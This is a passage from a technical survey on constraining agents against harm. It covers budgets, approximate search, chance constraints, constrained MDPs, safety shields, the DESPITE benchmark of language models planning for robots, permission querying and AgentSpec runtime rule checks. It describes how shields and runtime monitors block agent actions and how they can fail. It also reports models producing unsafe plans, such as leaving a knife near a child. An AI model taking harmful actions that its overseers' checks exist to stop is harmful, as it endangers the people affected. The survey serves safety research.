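The softbot can treat avoiding harm as one of these goals. Using the earlier points, free space is worth 50, keeping `film` 90, keeping `cache` 3 and leaving the mail uncompressed 10. The softbot may spend a fixed number of minutes:

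| Budget | Best plan | Value achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Do nothing | 103 |
| 30 minutes | Delete `cache` | 150 |
| 60 minutes | Archive `film`, then delete it | 153 |

With the largest budget, the softbot spends 38 extra minutes to gain 3 points, because time within the budget isn't penalised. Net-benefit planning, which subtracts a plan's cost from its value, would avoid this, and the softbot would again delete `cache`. The soft-goal compilation can turn net-benefit planning into ordinary cost-minimising planning. A budget also doesn't protect `film`. If the user valued disk space at 200 and allowed only one minute, the softbot would delete it.

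A budget makes the search easier when it limits the number of actions in a plan. If every action costs at least 1, a budget of *K* allows at most *K* actions. With 60 possible actions and a budget of 5, a program can try all of the roughly 778 million five-action sequences. *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* reports that, for a given budget, finding a lowest-cost plan with positive whole-number costs is as hard as finding a shortest plan. If costs can be zero or arbitrary positive fractions, the problem is much harder, because even a small budget may allow a very long plan.

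A harm budget is usually of this harder kind, because most actions do no harm and so use none of the budget. For example, a limit of 5 points on lost files allows any number of harmless steps. Planning with a limit of zero is the same as planning with a hard constraint.

### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A planner can also optimise approximately. *Bounded-suboptimal* search guarantees a plan that costs at most *w* times as much as the best one, for a *w* that the designer chooses. A common method is weighted A*, which multiplies the estimated remaining cost by *w* and so favours partial plans that seem close to the goal. The guarantee holds if the estimate, before multiplication, is never too high.

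In some domains, accepting an approximate solution removes the difficulty. Gupta and Nau's method for Blocksworld moves a block directly to its final position whenever possible and otherwise puts one on the table. It runs in polynomial time and never uses more than twice the minimum number of moves. Planning in general has no polynomial-time method with such a guarantee unless P equals PSPACE, because an approximate solution is still a plan, and finding any plan is PSPACE-hard.

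The guarantee covers the total cost, so it may allow serious harm. With *w* = 5, the softbot may accept any plan that costs up to 25 points. That limit allows compressing the mail but not deleting `film`. If `cache` doesn't exist, the best plan costs 22 points and the limit rises to 110, so the softbot may delete `film`, which costs 91.

Unrelated costs also weaken the guarantee. If every plan must start with a 60-minute disk scan, a plan that deletes `film` totals 151 points and one that deletes `cache` totals 65. The ratio between them falls from about 18 to 2.3, although the film is worth as much as before. A designer can avoid both problems by forbidding the loss of `film` and applying the factor *w* only to time and mess.

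*Anytime* search finds some plan quickly and keeps looking for better ones until it runs out of time, but the early plans can be bad. A planner that considers short plans first may start with the single action that deletes `film`, and an interruption at that point would leave it with the worst option in the table. If the softbot is allowed to miss its goal, the planner can start with "do nothing" as its current best plan. It then switches only to plans that are better by the user's numbers, so it never adopts deleting `film`, which is worse than doing nothing.

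### The thrifty agent

Weld and Etzioni wanted a *thrifty* agent to obey their `min-consume` constraint. A planner can check a `dont-disturb` constraint by looking at one plan, but to check that a plan uses the least tape, it must compare that plan with the alternatives. This makes `min-consume` an optimisation problem, so their objection to utility functions applies to it as well.

Suppose the softbot must free 50 GB by archiving and deleting some files of 35, 30, 28, 24 and 22 GB, using as little tape as possible. If it starts with the largest file, it uses 65 GB of tape. If it starts with the smallest, it uses 74 GB. The best choice is to archive the 28 and 22 GB files, which use exactly 50 GB. With 20 files, there are about a million combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard.

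If the file sizes are whole gigabytes, a program can avoid trying every combination by recording which totals it can reach as it adds each file. For 20 files that total 500 GB, this takes about 10,000 steps. The method works only because archiving one file doesn't change what the softbot can do with the rest.

Replacing "as little as possible" with a fixed limit helps only if the limit is generous. A limit of 50 GB of tape is as hard to meet as the original constraint. With a limit of 85 GB, the softbot can archive the five files in any order and stop as soon as it has freed enough space. It has freed less than 50 GB before it archives its last file, and no file is larger than 35 GB, so it always stays within the limit.

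## Safety rules when outcomes are uncertain

A rule that forbids any chance of losing a protected file prevents the softbot from deleting any such file, even after copying it to tape, because a tape drive can report a successful copy when the tape is unreadable. If this happens one time in a thousand, and reading every tape back cuts the chance of an unreadable copy to one in a million, the rule still forbids the deletion.

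In classical planning, an agent can always obey such rules by doing nothing, but this no longer works when things can go wrong by themselves. For example, leaving `paper.tex` where it is carries a risk because the disk may fail overnight. If every option carries a risk, including waiting, the rule forbids them all. Telling the softbot to take the least risky option doesn't help much either, because if each further check of the tape makes a loss slightly less likely, the softbot will keep checking and never free the space.

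### Thresholds and the two skiers

A safety rule that ignores small risks, for instance by allowing any action with at most a 0.1% chance of harm, can still permit a large total risk. If the risks are independent, 1,000 actions at that limit have a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of causing harm at least once. Whether the rule allows a task also depends on how the designer divides it into actions. If deleting each file carries a 0.1% risk, the rule forbids a single command that deletes 1,000 files but allows 1,000 commands that delete one file each.

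Absolute moral prohibitions raise the same problem. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) considers a ban on intentionally killing an innocent person. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may be unaware of the danger and so be innocent. If any chance that he is innocent rules out shooting, the same principle seems to rule out punishing criminals, since no court is ever completely certain of guilt.

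Suppose the prohibition applies only when the chance of innocence exceeds 5%. Two skiers each threaten a different group of ten people, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The threshold permits shooting either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the threshold seems to forbid shooting both.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends the threshold. On an individualist view, the prohibition protects each person separately, so one shouldn't add up risks to different people. Each skier faces a 4% chance of being wrongly shot, which is within the limit.

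The individualist reply helps a softbot only in some cases. If 1,000 deletions each put a different user's file at a 0.1% risk, every user is within the limit, although somebody will probably lose a file. If all 1,000 put the same file at risk, its owner faces a 63% risk of losing it, and an individualist has to count that combined risk.

Another reply is to apply the limit to a whole course of action. The first shot then uses up most of the allowance, so the limit rules out the second shot and the second group of ten dies, although the evidence against both skiers was equally strong. Someone also has to decide where a course of action ends. If it ends with each order, as it does under Weld and Etzioni's constraints, a long series of orders brings back the original problem.

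### How uncertainty changes the cost of planning

A limit on risk is useful only if a planner can find plans that respect it. How much computation this takes depends on what the agent can observe, whether the plan must be certain to succeed, and whether the input lists every state or describes the states compactly with fluents.

| What the agent observes | Certain success, states listed | Certain success, compact description | Success with a given probability |
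|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Polynomial | EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial with states listed, EXPTIME-complete if compact |
| Nothing | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Part of the state | EXPTIME-complete | Complete for doubly exponential time | Undecidable |

An agent that observes everything can see whether `archive` worked and repeat it if necessary. An agent that observes nothing needs one fixed sequence of actions that works in every case. An agent that observes part of the state must keep track of the set of states it might be in and choose its actions based on that set. Five fluents give 32 states, but about 4.3 billion possible sets of states for the agent to distinguish.

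Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved the undecidability results by starting from probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of symbols and move at random among a finite number of states. No program can always determine whether there is a string that makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. If each symbol is an action and acceptance means reaching the goal, a string is a plan for an agent that observes nothing. The result also covers plans that must avoid certain states with a given probability, and the paper extends it to approximate answers.

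No program can decide in every case whether an agent that sees only part of its environment can keep the chance of losing a file below 1%. The agent's knowledge consists of probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a tape is readable, and these can take infinitely many values, so a planner can't check every case. This is usually a more useful question than whether the agent can be certain to keep the file, which a program can decide given enough time. Certainty depends only on which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of states to check.

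This result depends on plans of unlimited length. If plans have at most polynomially many steps and the input lists the states, the problem is NP-complete for an agent that observes nothing and PSPACE-complete for one that observes part of the state. A designer can restrict the agent to a policy that reacts only to the latest observation. Deciding whether a good enough policy of this kind exists is NP-complete, and *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value unless P equals NP.

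### Limits on expected harm

When the agent can observe the full state, a *constrained Markov decision process* limits risk with less computation. It assigns both a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) to taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent seeks the highest expected reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget *B*.

Dynamic programming, the usual method for solving Markov decision processes, finds the best action in each state by working backwards. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that this doesn't generally work with constraints. The best action in one state may depend on how much of the constraint's budget the agent uses in other states.

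A *linear program* handles all the states together. It maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. Here the variable *x*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later times discounted by γ. The program maximises Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions, subject to three conditions:

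- For every state *s′*, Σₐ *x*(*s′*, *a*) = μ(*s′*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *x*(*s*, *a*). Here *P* is the probability of moving to *s′*, and μ(*s′*) is the probability of starting there, so the agent leaves each state as often as it arrives.
- Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) × *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B*, which keeps the expected cost within the budget.
- No *x*(*s*, *a*) is negative.

The solution gives a policy, which is to take action *a* in state *s* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of the variables for *s*. A computer can solve linear programs in polynomial time, but this one has a variable for every state-action pair. For 20 files, with 41 fluents and 60 actions, that is up to 132 trillion variables.

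The best policy may choose between actions at random. Suppose a quick copy is worth 10 points but loses the file 4% of the time, while a checked copy is worth 4 points and never loses it. If the limit on expected losses is 1%, the best policy makes a quick copy a quarter of the time, which gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 points. An agent that isn't allowed to randomise has to make the checked copy and earns only 4. When there is only one such limit, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state.

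Randomising can be hard to defend to the person affected, because the limit holds only on average. A user whose file gets the quick copy faces a 4% risk. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

Ruling out randomness makes the problem harder. Suppose the softbot can make a quick copy of any of 20 files. Each quick copy saves some minutes and adds some risk, and the total risk must stay within a fixed limit. If the softbot may randomise, it can rank the files by minutes saved per unit of risk, make quick copies from the top of the list, and toss a weighted coin for the file that only partly fits within the limit. Without randomness, it has to choose the best of about a million subsets of the files. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. *Approximate Constrained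 Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) reports that Feinberg proved NP-hardness for deterministic policies even when the input lists every state.

McMahan's method finds a policy that stays within the budget and comes as close to the best deterministic policy as the designer wants. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the precision, so it takes longer to get within 0.1% than within 1%. It handles only one limit. With two, such as separate budgets for lost files and for money, finding any deterministic policy that meets both is NP-hard.

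Limiting an agent's resources, like banning randomness, can make planning difficult. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) shows that such limits can make the problem NP-complete even where randomising brings no benefit.

A budget that applies only at the start can also permit bad behaviour later, because a policy may offset a dangerous situation late in the plan against low costs early on or against other outcomes where nothing goes wrong. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history that can occur.

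The agent may then need to remember how it reached its current state. In a version of their example, the softbot is equally likely to work for a cautious user, who accepts no risk, or a relaxed user, who accepts some. Both jobs lead to the same state, where the softbot can make a quick copy. If its policy depends only on the current state, it can never make the quick copy, because that would break the cautious user's limit. If it remembers which user it is working for, it can make quick copies for the relaxed user only.

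Gan and Mandal proved that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard if the policy cannot use memory. Allowing memory makes the problem easier. Their algorithm computes, for each state, which combinations of future reward and cost the agent can still achieve. During execution, the agent only has to remember its current target combination, which summarises the relevant history. The resulting policy comes within a chosen margin of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most another chosen margin. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the input lists the states.

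### Dividing a risk budget

Under a limit on expected harm, a 1% chance of losing one file counts the same as a 0.01% chance of losing a hundred files. A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability of a bad outcome, such as losing any file or losing more than 10 GB.

If the bad outcome is a single event, the same linear program works. The designer sets the cost to 1 when the softbot first loses a file and 0 at all other times, without discounting, so the expected cost equals the probability of a loss. Limiting the probability that a running total of losses gets too high is much harder, because the right action depends on how much the agent has already lost. McMahan reports that finding any deterministic policy that satisfies one such constraint is NP-hard, and that no efficient method can approximate the best one.

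A common simplification is to divide the permitted risk among the actions. This works because the probability of at least one bad event is at most the sum of the events' separate probabilities. If 1,000 actions share a permitted risk of 1% equally, each may carry a risk of 0.001%, and the planner can check each action separately.

Dividing the risk limit equally among files can waste time. Suppose the softbot copies nine small files and `film`, and each unchecked copy has a 0.9% chance of failing. One check reduces the risk to 0.09% and two reduce it to 0.009%. A check takes one minute for a small file and 30 minutes for `film`. With a total limit of 1%, equal shares of 0.1% require one check for every file, which takes 39 minutes. If the softbot instead checks each small file twice and `film` not at all, the total risk is 0.981% and the checks take only 18 minutes.

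However, that plan puts almost all the risk on the most valuable file. The limit counts only whether at least one file is lost, so a designer who cares which file is lost needs a separate limit for `film` or a cost that reflects its value.

The sum can also greatly overstate the danger. If the ten copies fail only when a faulty tape drive ruins them all, and the probability of this is 0.09%, then the chance of losing anything is also 0.09%. Adding the ten risks gives 0.9%, so a planner with a limit of 0.5% would reject an acceptable plan.

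Replanning can make a safety rule too permissive. If the softbot replans after every success and allows itself a new 1% chance of harm each time, the total chance of harm can reach about 63% after a hundred plans. The planner therefore has to count the risk of each new plan against the original 1% limit.

### How a shield works

An agent that learns by trial and error has no finished plan to check. A designer can still place a shield between the agent and the world to block unsafe actions, however the agent chooses them.

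Suppose that someone else may wipe the softbot's tape at any moment, and the softbot must never lose `paper.tex`. A program computes the shield as follows:

1. It marks every state that breaks the rule. Here, these are the states where the file is on neither disk nor tape.
2. It marks every other state where, whatever the agent does, the next state may be a marked one. If the file is only on tape, someone may wipe the tape before `retrieve` runs, so the program marks that state too.
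3. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark. From each unmarked state, the agent can stay safe indefinitely.
4. During execution, the shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. It therefore blocks `delete` even when the tape holds a good copy.

The additional marked states are like the traps in classical planning, except that they also account for what other people may do.

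*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so opening it can add six litres before the agent can close it. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Combining the rule with the model of the tank gave 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

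The team also tested shields on robots in small grids, a simulated car and a submarine game. The shields for the grids and the car took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's score. The safety rules in these tests concerned only a few simple facts, such as the car's distance from the walls.

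With suitable bookkeeping, the time to compute a shield grows in proportion to the length of the full list of states, actions and outcomes. But the number of states doubles with each additional fluent, and when the input is a compact description, deciding whether the agent can stay safe is EXPTIME-complete. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the number of states by modelling only what the rule depends on. The tank's shield, for example, ignores the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn. The guarantee then holds only if the simplified model includes everything that can really happen.

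### Shields that allow some risk

A shield that blocks any action that might lead to harm, however unlikely, can stop an agent from doing much at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) makes the shield's strictness adjustable and always leaves the safest action available. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that blocks actions above a risk threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the tool allows the least unsafe ones.

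*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that thresholds for individual actions don't limit the total risk. Suppose a drone can take up to two shortcuts, each with a 10% chance of a crash, before a landing that fails 10% of the time. The total risk is 10% without shortcuts, 19% with one and 27.1% with both. If the limit on total risk is 20%, the drone may take only one shortcut. But a fixed threshold for each action allows both or neither, because each shortcut adds the same risk when judged on its own.

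A shield can instead keep a running total of the risk added by shortcuts. The limit leaves 10 percentage points above the unavoidable risk. The first shortcut uses 9 of them, and the second would use another 8.1 (9 multiplied by the 90% chance of surviving the first). The shield therefore allows the first and blocks the second.

Even a tally can fail when the agent might have ended up in a different situation. Suppose the softbot gets job A or job B with equal probability, and behaving recklessly in either job always loses a file. If the limit on the risk of losing a file is 50%, an agent that is reckless in only one of the jobs meets it, but an agent that is reckless in both does not. A shield that has information only about the current job can't distinguish these agents. The tally reaches 50% in either job, so the shield allows the reckless choice in both, and the total risk is 100%.

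Heck and colleagues used such a case to prove that no shield can always enforce a limit between 0 and 100% without sometimes blocking an agent that would have met the limit. As with the two skiers, choices that are acceptable individually are unacceptable in combination.

They therefore build shields from recorded decisions. Each shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. The program then adds one recorded decision at a time and keeps it only if the worst agent the shield would now allow still meets the limit. In the example, if the shield comes to allow recklessness in job A, it will then always forbid recklessness in job B, so the order of the records matters.

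The table shows their results for an agent that ignored safety, in a power-management problem with a limit of 1% and a drone-delivery problem with a limit of 20%.

| Shield | Power: chance of harm | Power: actions allowed | Drone: chance of harm | Drone: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold for each action | 47.9% | about 100% | 24.0% | about 100% |
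| Built from records | 1.0% | 79.2% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built while acting | 1.0% | 79.0% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The threshold had no effect on either agent. The shields built from records met both limits, but increased the drone's freedom much more than the power manager's. Under the same 20% limit, they allowed only 85.5% of a cautious drone's actions, even though its risk without a shield was 1.4%.

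The shield built while the agent acts handled at least 700 decisions a second on models with up to 87,000 states. All of these shields require a model in which every probability is correct.

When an agent can only partly observe its environment, a shield must track every state the environment could be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that computing such a shield is EXPTIME-complete, and it uses smaller shields for separate parts of the problem. Four parts with ten fluents each have 4,096 states in total, while a single model with all 40 fluents has 1.1 trillion. This saving requires that safety can be judged separately for each part, because no local shield can detect harm that arises only from a combination of facts in different parts.

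*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates the safe states from data in problems where the transition probabilities depend linearly on known features. It uses some of the data to enlarge the set of states the shield treats as safe and separate data to certify the result, so that a state added because of a lucky sample is not certified with that same sample. The guarantee is only probabilistic, and the method needs an initial shield.

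### Safety constraints in an office assistant

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), the first direct reply to Weld and Etzioni's call, combined hard constraints with the decision-theoretic planning that Weld and Etzioni had hoped to avoid. Its agents assist people in an office and must decide when to act by themselves and when to ask. Pynadath and Tambe modelled these decisions as Markov decision processes because an agent that waits for one person's answer may hold up a whole team.

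One paper adds four types of safety constraint to planning when outcomes are uncertain. The constraints forbid or require particular behaviour. The paper's algorithm modifies the standard methods for computing an optimal policy so that the policy obeys the constraints. The paper proves the algorithm correct and reports results from a real deployment.

The constraints protect users when the agent's estimates of value are wrong. Suppose an assistant estimates that cancelling a meeting would do 5 points of harm, when it would really do the team 500. If waiting for an answer would do 10 points of harm, the assistant will cancel without asking. A constraint against cancelling without permission prevents this, even if nobody has noticed the error.

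How the user words a constraint matters more when outcomes are uncertain. If messages sometimes fail to arrive, the assistant can't guarantee that it will satisfy "No attendee may be unaware of a delay." It can always follow "Send every attendee a message before delaying a meeting," although someone who doesn't receive the message may still wait in an empty room.

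## Planners that must recognise harm for themselves

Pynadath and Tambe's office assistant obeyed constraints that its users had written. Suppose instead that nobody has written a rule about knives, and someone tells a household robot, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The robot may leave the knife on the table because its planner doesn't recognise the danger. Even with a rule against leaving knives within a child's reach, the robot may do the same if nothing makes it follow the rule.

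If a planner has no information about a danger, faster computation will only help it find the same plan sooner. A quick check on each action can help enforce a rule, but only after somebody has stated the rule correctly.

### The DESPITE benchmark

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested whether language models recognise dangers when they plan for robots. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks. Each is a classical planning problem with an added counter, *d*, that starts at 0. Certain actions raise *d* under specified conditions. In one task, putting a knife on the table raises *d* if `child_near(table)` is true. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and *d* is still 0 at the end.

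The language model receives the goal, the starting state and the ordinary preconditions and effects of every action. It can see that `child_near(table)` is true, but it doesn't receive the counter or the conditions that raise it. It might return either of these plans:

- go to the table and put the knife on it;
- go to the table, open the drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer.

Both reach the goal, but the first raises *d*. A program detects this by simulating the plan, so the result doesn't depend on another language model's output.

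These tasks need little computation. A typical one takes about five actions, and the team used ordinary planning software to produce a safe and an unsafe reference plan for each. A planner given the danger conditions could therefore find a safe plan, but the language models have to work out those conditions themselves.

The team started from household planning benchmarks, American hospital records of injuries and a database of social norms. A language model turned this material into 33,728 candidate tasks. Automatic checks removed 46% of them, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the rest. The reviewers rejected 55% of those drawn from the social norms database, where it was hardest to judge whether a human taboo should apply to a robot.

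Zhang and colleagues report three main measures:

- *Feasibility*, or planning ability, is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal.
- *Safety* is the share for which the plan reaches the goal without triggering a danger.
- *Safety intention*, or safety awareness, is the share for which the plan triggers no danger, whether or not it would work.

To measure safety awareness, the program makes each action's preconditions true before simulating it. If a model's plan leaves out the step of opening the drawer before putting the knife inside, the plan fails but still counts as avoiding the danger. If the plan instead puts the knife on the table without first going there, it also fails, but *d* rises and the plan counts as dangerous.

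An empty plan triggers no danger either, so it counts as aware by this definition. The program also skips any action the task doesn't define. Human judgements agreed with the measure on all 50 plans the team inspected, but the scores of models that rarely produce a working plan are still hard to interpret.

### Planning ability and safety awareness

The main comparison covered 23 models on 1,044 tasks, which the team selected because they had been difficult for seven models. Eighteen were open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but their safety awareness ranged only from 38% to 57%. Three proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored 71% to 81% on safety awareness.

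| Model | Plan works | Plan works and is safe | Safety awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 0% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 51.4% | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |

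Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 27 percentage points in planning ability and 4.5 in safety awareness. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's planning ability by about 48 points and its safety awareness by about 10, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the high safety awareness of the three proprietary models. Proprietary training alone doesn't explain it either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which the team classed as non-reasoning models, scored 50.3% and 54.5%.

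Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner. Zhang and colleagues give its rate of dangerous plans as 28.3% in their abstract and 28.7% in their results section. Both figures are consistent with the 1,044 difficult tasks. The 28.3% is the share of plans that work but are dangerous, and the 28.7% apparently also includes the 0.4% of tasks for which the model found no working plan.

Zhang and colleagues report that a model's safety rate is close to its planning ability multiplied by its safety awareness. This holds almost automatically for the best planners, because their planning ability is nearly 100% and multiplying by it changes little. The formula is less accurate for weaker planners. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, it gives 53.2% × 47.2%, or about 25%, but only 16.8% of the model's plans both worked and were safe. Even without the formula, once nearly all of a model's plans work, it can become much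 safer only by avoiding more dangers.

The team ran the proprietary models in November 2025, and developers have released newer ones since. The percentages also come from tasks chosen for their difficulty.

### Which dangers the models missed

The models had more trouble recognising violations of privacy or social norms than physical dangers. GPT-5 planned safely on 86.9% of the difficult tasks with physical dangers, but on only 63.5% of those with social ones. In one task, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting for it to end. The social tasks need slightly fewer actions on average, so longer plans don't explain the difference.

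General side-effect measures would probably give the interruption little or no penalty, as with the hospital patient woken at night.

Models also missed more dangers when the safe plan needed extra actions, such as opening and closing the drawer, even though those tasks were no harder to plan. At least one model produced an unsafe plan in 74.1% of tasks where the danger was to nearby objects or the environment, compared with 65.2% where it was to a person.

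In a separate test, the team added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini still found a working plan almost every time, but its safety awareness fell by 24.4 points. A robot in a real kitchen has many irrelevant actions to choose from, so it may miss more dangers there than in the benchmark.

### Asking the user which changes matter

A planner that can't tell whether a change is harmful can ask the user. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) proposed that an agent should change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. If the user forgets to mention a feature, the result is a slower plan, or none, instead of the damage that could occur if the agent were free to change anything not covered by a list of dont-disturb constraints.

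In the 2018 setting, the agent already has a safe plan and can ask one question to find a better one. It chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most it could lose by asking that question instead of another.

Suppose the softbot can safely free disk space by archiving `film`, which takes 40 minutes. Deleting `cache` would take 2 minutes and compressing the mail 12, but the softbot needs permission for either. If it asks about `cache` and the user refuses, it spends 40 minutes when asking about the mail instead might have reduced this to 12, so its maximum regret is 28 minutes. If it asks about the mail and the user refuses, it spends 40 minutes when asking about `cache` might have reduced this to 2, so its maximum regret is 38 minutes. To minimise its maximum regret, the softbot should ask about `cache`.

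Choosing a question can take far more computation than this example suggests. If 20 features are uncertain and each question covers three of them, the agent has 1,140 possible questions. The user might permit any of about a million combinations of features, so checking every question against every combination would take more than a billion comparisons. Zhang, Durfee and Singh reported that their method was faster than a more exhaustive approach and found better questions than the best known heuristic.

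Sometimes the agent starts with no plan it knows to be safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) describe a robot that has to reach a switch when every route would dirty a carpet, move a box or open a door. The robot asks questions such as "Can I move box b1 away?" until it finds a permitted route or proves that none exists. It tries to minimise the expected number of questions.

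Suppose the robot can either cross the carpet or take a route that requires both moving a box and opening a door. It estimates a 50% chance that the user will let it cross the carpet, and a 90% chance for each of the other two permissions. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.95 questions on average, because a "yes" to that question is enough. Asking about the box first takes 2.09, even though the user is more likely to allow the robot to move it.

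To find the best order of questions in general, the robot must plan for every possible stage of the conversation. Each of 20 features can be permitted, forbidden or still unknown, which gives about 3.5 billion stages. Zhang, Durfee and Singh found that their method needed less computation than brute force and chose better questions than greedy rules based only on the next answer.

The agent can ask only about changes that its model represents. In the knife task, the user has asked the robot to put the knife down, so the robot already has permission to move it. The robot would ask about the danger only if its model included a fact such as "the child can reach the knife".

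### Learning from labelled runs

People can often recognise harm after seeing it, even if they didn't think to forbid it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that pushes a box over a rug without any information that this will dirty the rug. The robot can learn from user feedback that pushing a box there is undesirable.

Some harm depends on a whole sequence of actions. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, consider a car that drives fast through puddles. Its user may tolerate this occasionally, but not if the car keeps splashing pedestrians. A fixed penalty for each splash can't represent this preference, because the twentieth splash adds the same penalty as the first.

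The designer could add a splash counter to the state, but if the car can drive through up to 100 puddles, the counter has 101 possible values and can multiply the number of states by 101. The designer also has to know in advance that splashes matter.

Srivastava and colleagues instead train a *finite state controller*, a small machine that summarises what has happened so far. It reads simple descriptions of each step, such as "high speed" and "puddle with pedestrians", moves between a limited number of internal nodes, and predicts at the end how serious the side effects were. The planner pairs each of its own states with each node, so 10,000 states and 5 nodes give a problem with 50,000 states, which is small enough to solve with a linear program. The user sets limits on how often side effects may occur and how much worse the car may do on its main task.

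Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, use a neural network that reads the complete sequence of states and actions. People label past runs with categories such as "none", "mild" or "severe", which are easier to supply than numerical penalties. The network learns to estimate the probability that a new run belongs to each category. The agent then maximises its reward subject to a limit for each category of harm:

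average of *Ĉ*ᵢ(τ) ≤ *d*ᵢ

Here τ is a complete run, *Ĉ*ᵢ(τ) is the network's estimate of whether τ belongs to category *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the largest share of runs the designer will allow in that category. During training, the penalty on category *i* rises while the average estimate is above *d*ᵢ and falls while it is below. Low and colleagues report that their method met complex limits of this kind in several test domains and outperformed the previous best method on simpler side effects.

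The limit applies to the network's estimates of harm, not to the actual harm. Suppose the designer allows severe harm in at most 5% of runs, and the network recognises only 80% of severe runs. With no false alarms, the agent could cause severe harm in 6.25% of runs and still appear to meet the limit. Training may widen the gap between estimated and actual harm, because it favours high-reward runs that the network wrongly classifies as harmless.

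To get labels for their experiments, Low and colleagues first trained an agent without regard to side effects, then labelled the runs it produced. This harms nobody in a simulator, but an agent that gathers such data in the real world has to do some damage before it can learn to avoid it.

### Checking rules while an agent acts

When somebody has already identified a harm, a separate program can check the agent's actions against a formal rule. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, developed a language for writing such rules for agents based on language models. A rule about money transfers works in three steps:

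1. The program intercepts the agent's command just before a transfer.
2. It checks whether the recipient is a verified family member.
3. If not, it asks the user to confirm the transfer.

A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the language model reconsider.

These checks take very little time. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for agents that write code and 1.11 for simulated household robots. The coding agents ran for 25.4 seconds on average, and a hundred checks would add less than 0.3 seconds. Waiting for a user or a language model to respond can take much longer.

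With hand-written rules, the household robot completed none of the dangerous instructions in ten categories, compared with up to 79% before. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule used a list of objects that may get wet to stop the robot from pouring water on a laptop. A person wrote that list, giving the robot the kind of knowledge that DESPITE does not provide.

Some alarms were unnecessary. In the coding tests, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the team judged 58 of them harmless on inspection.

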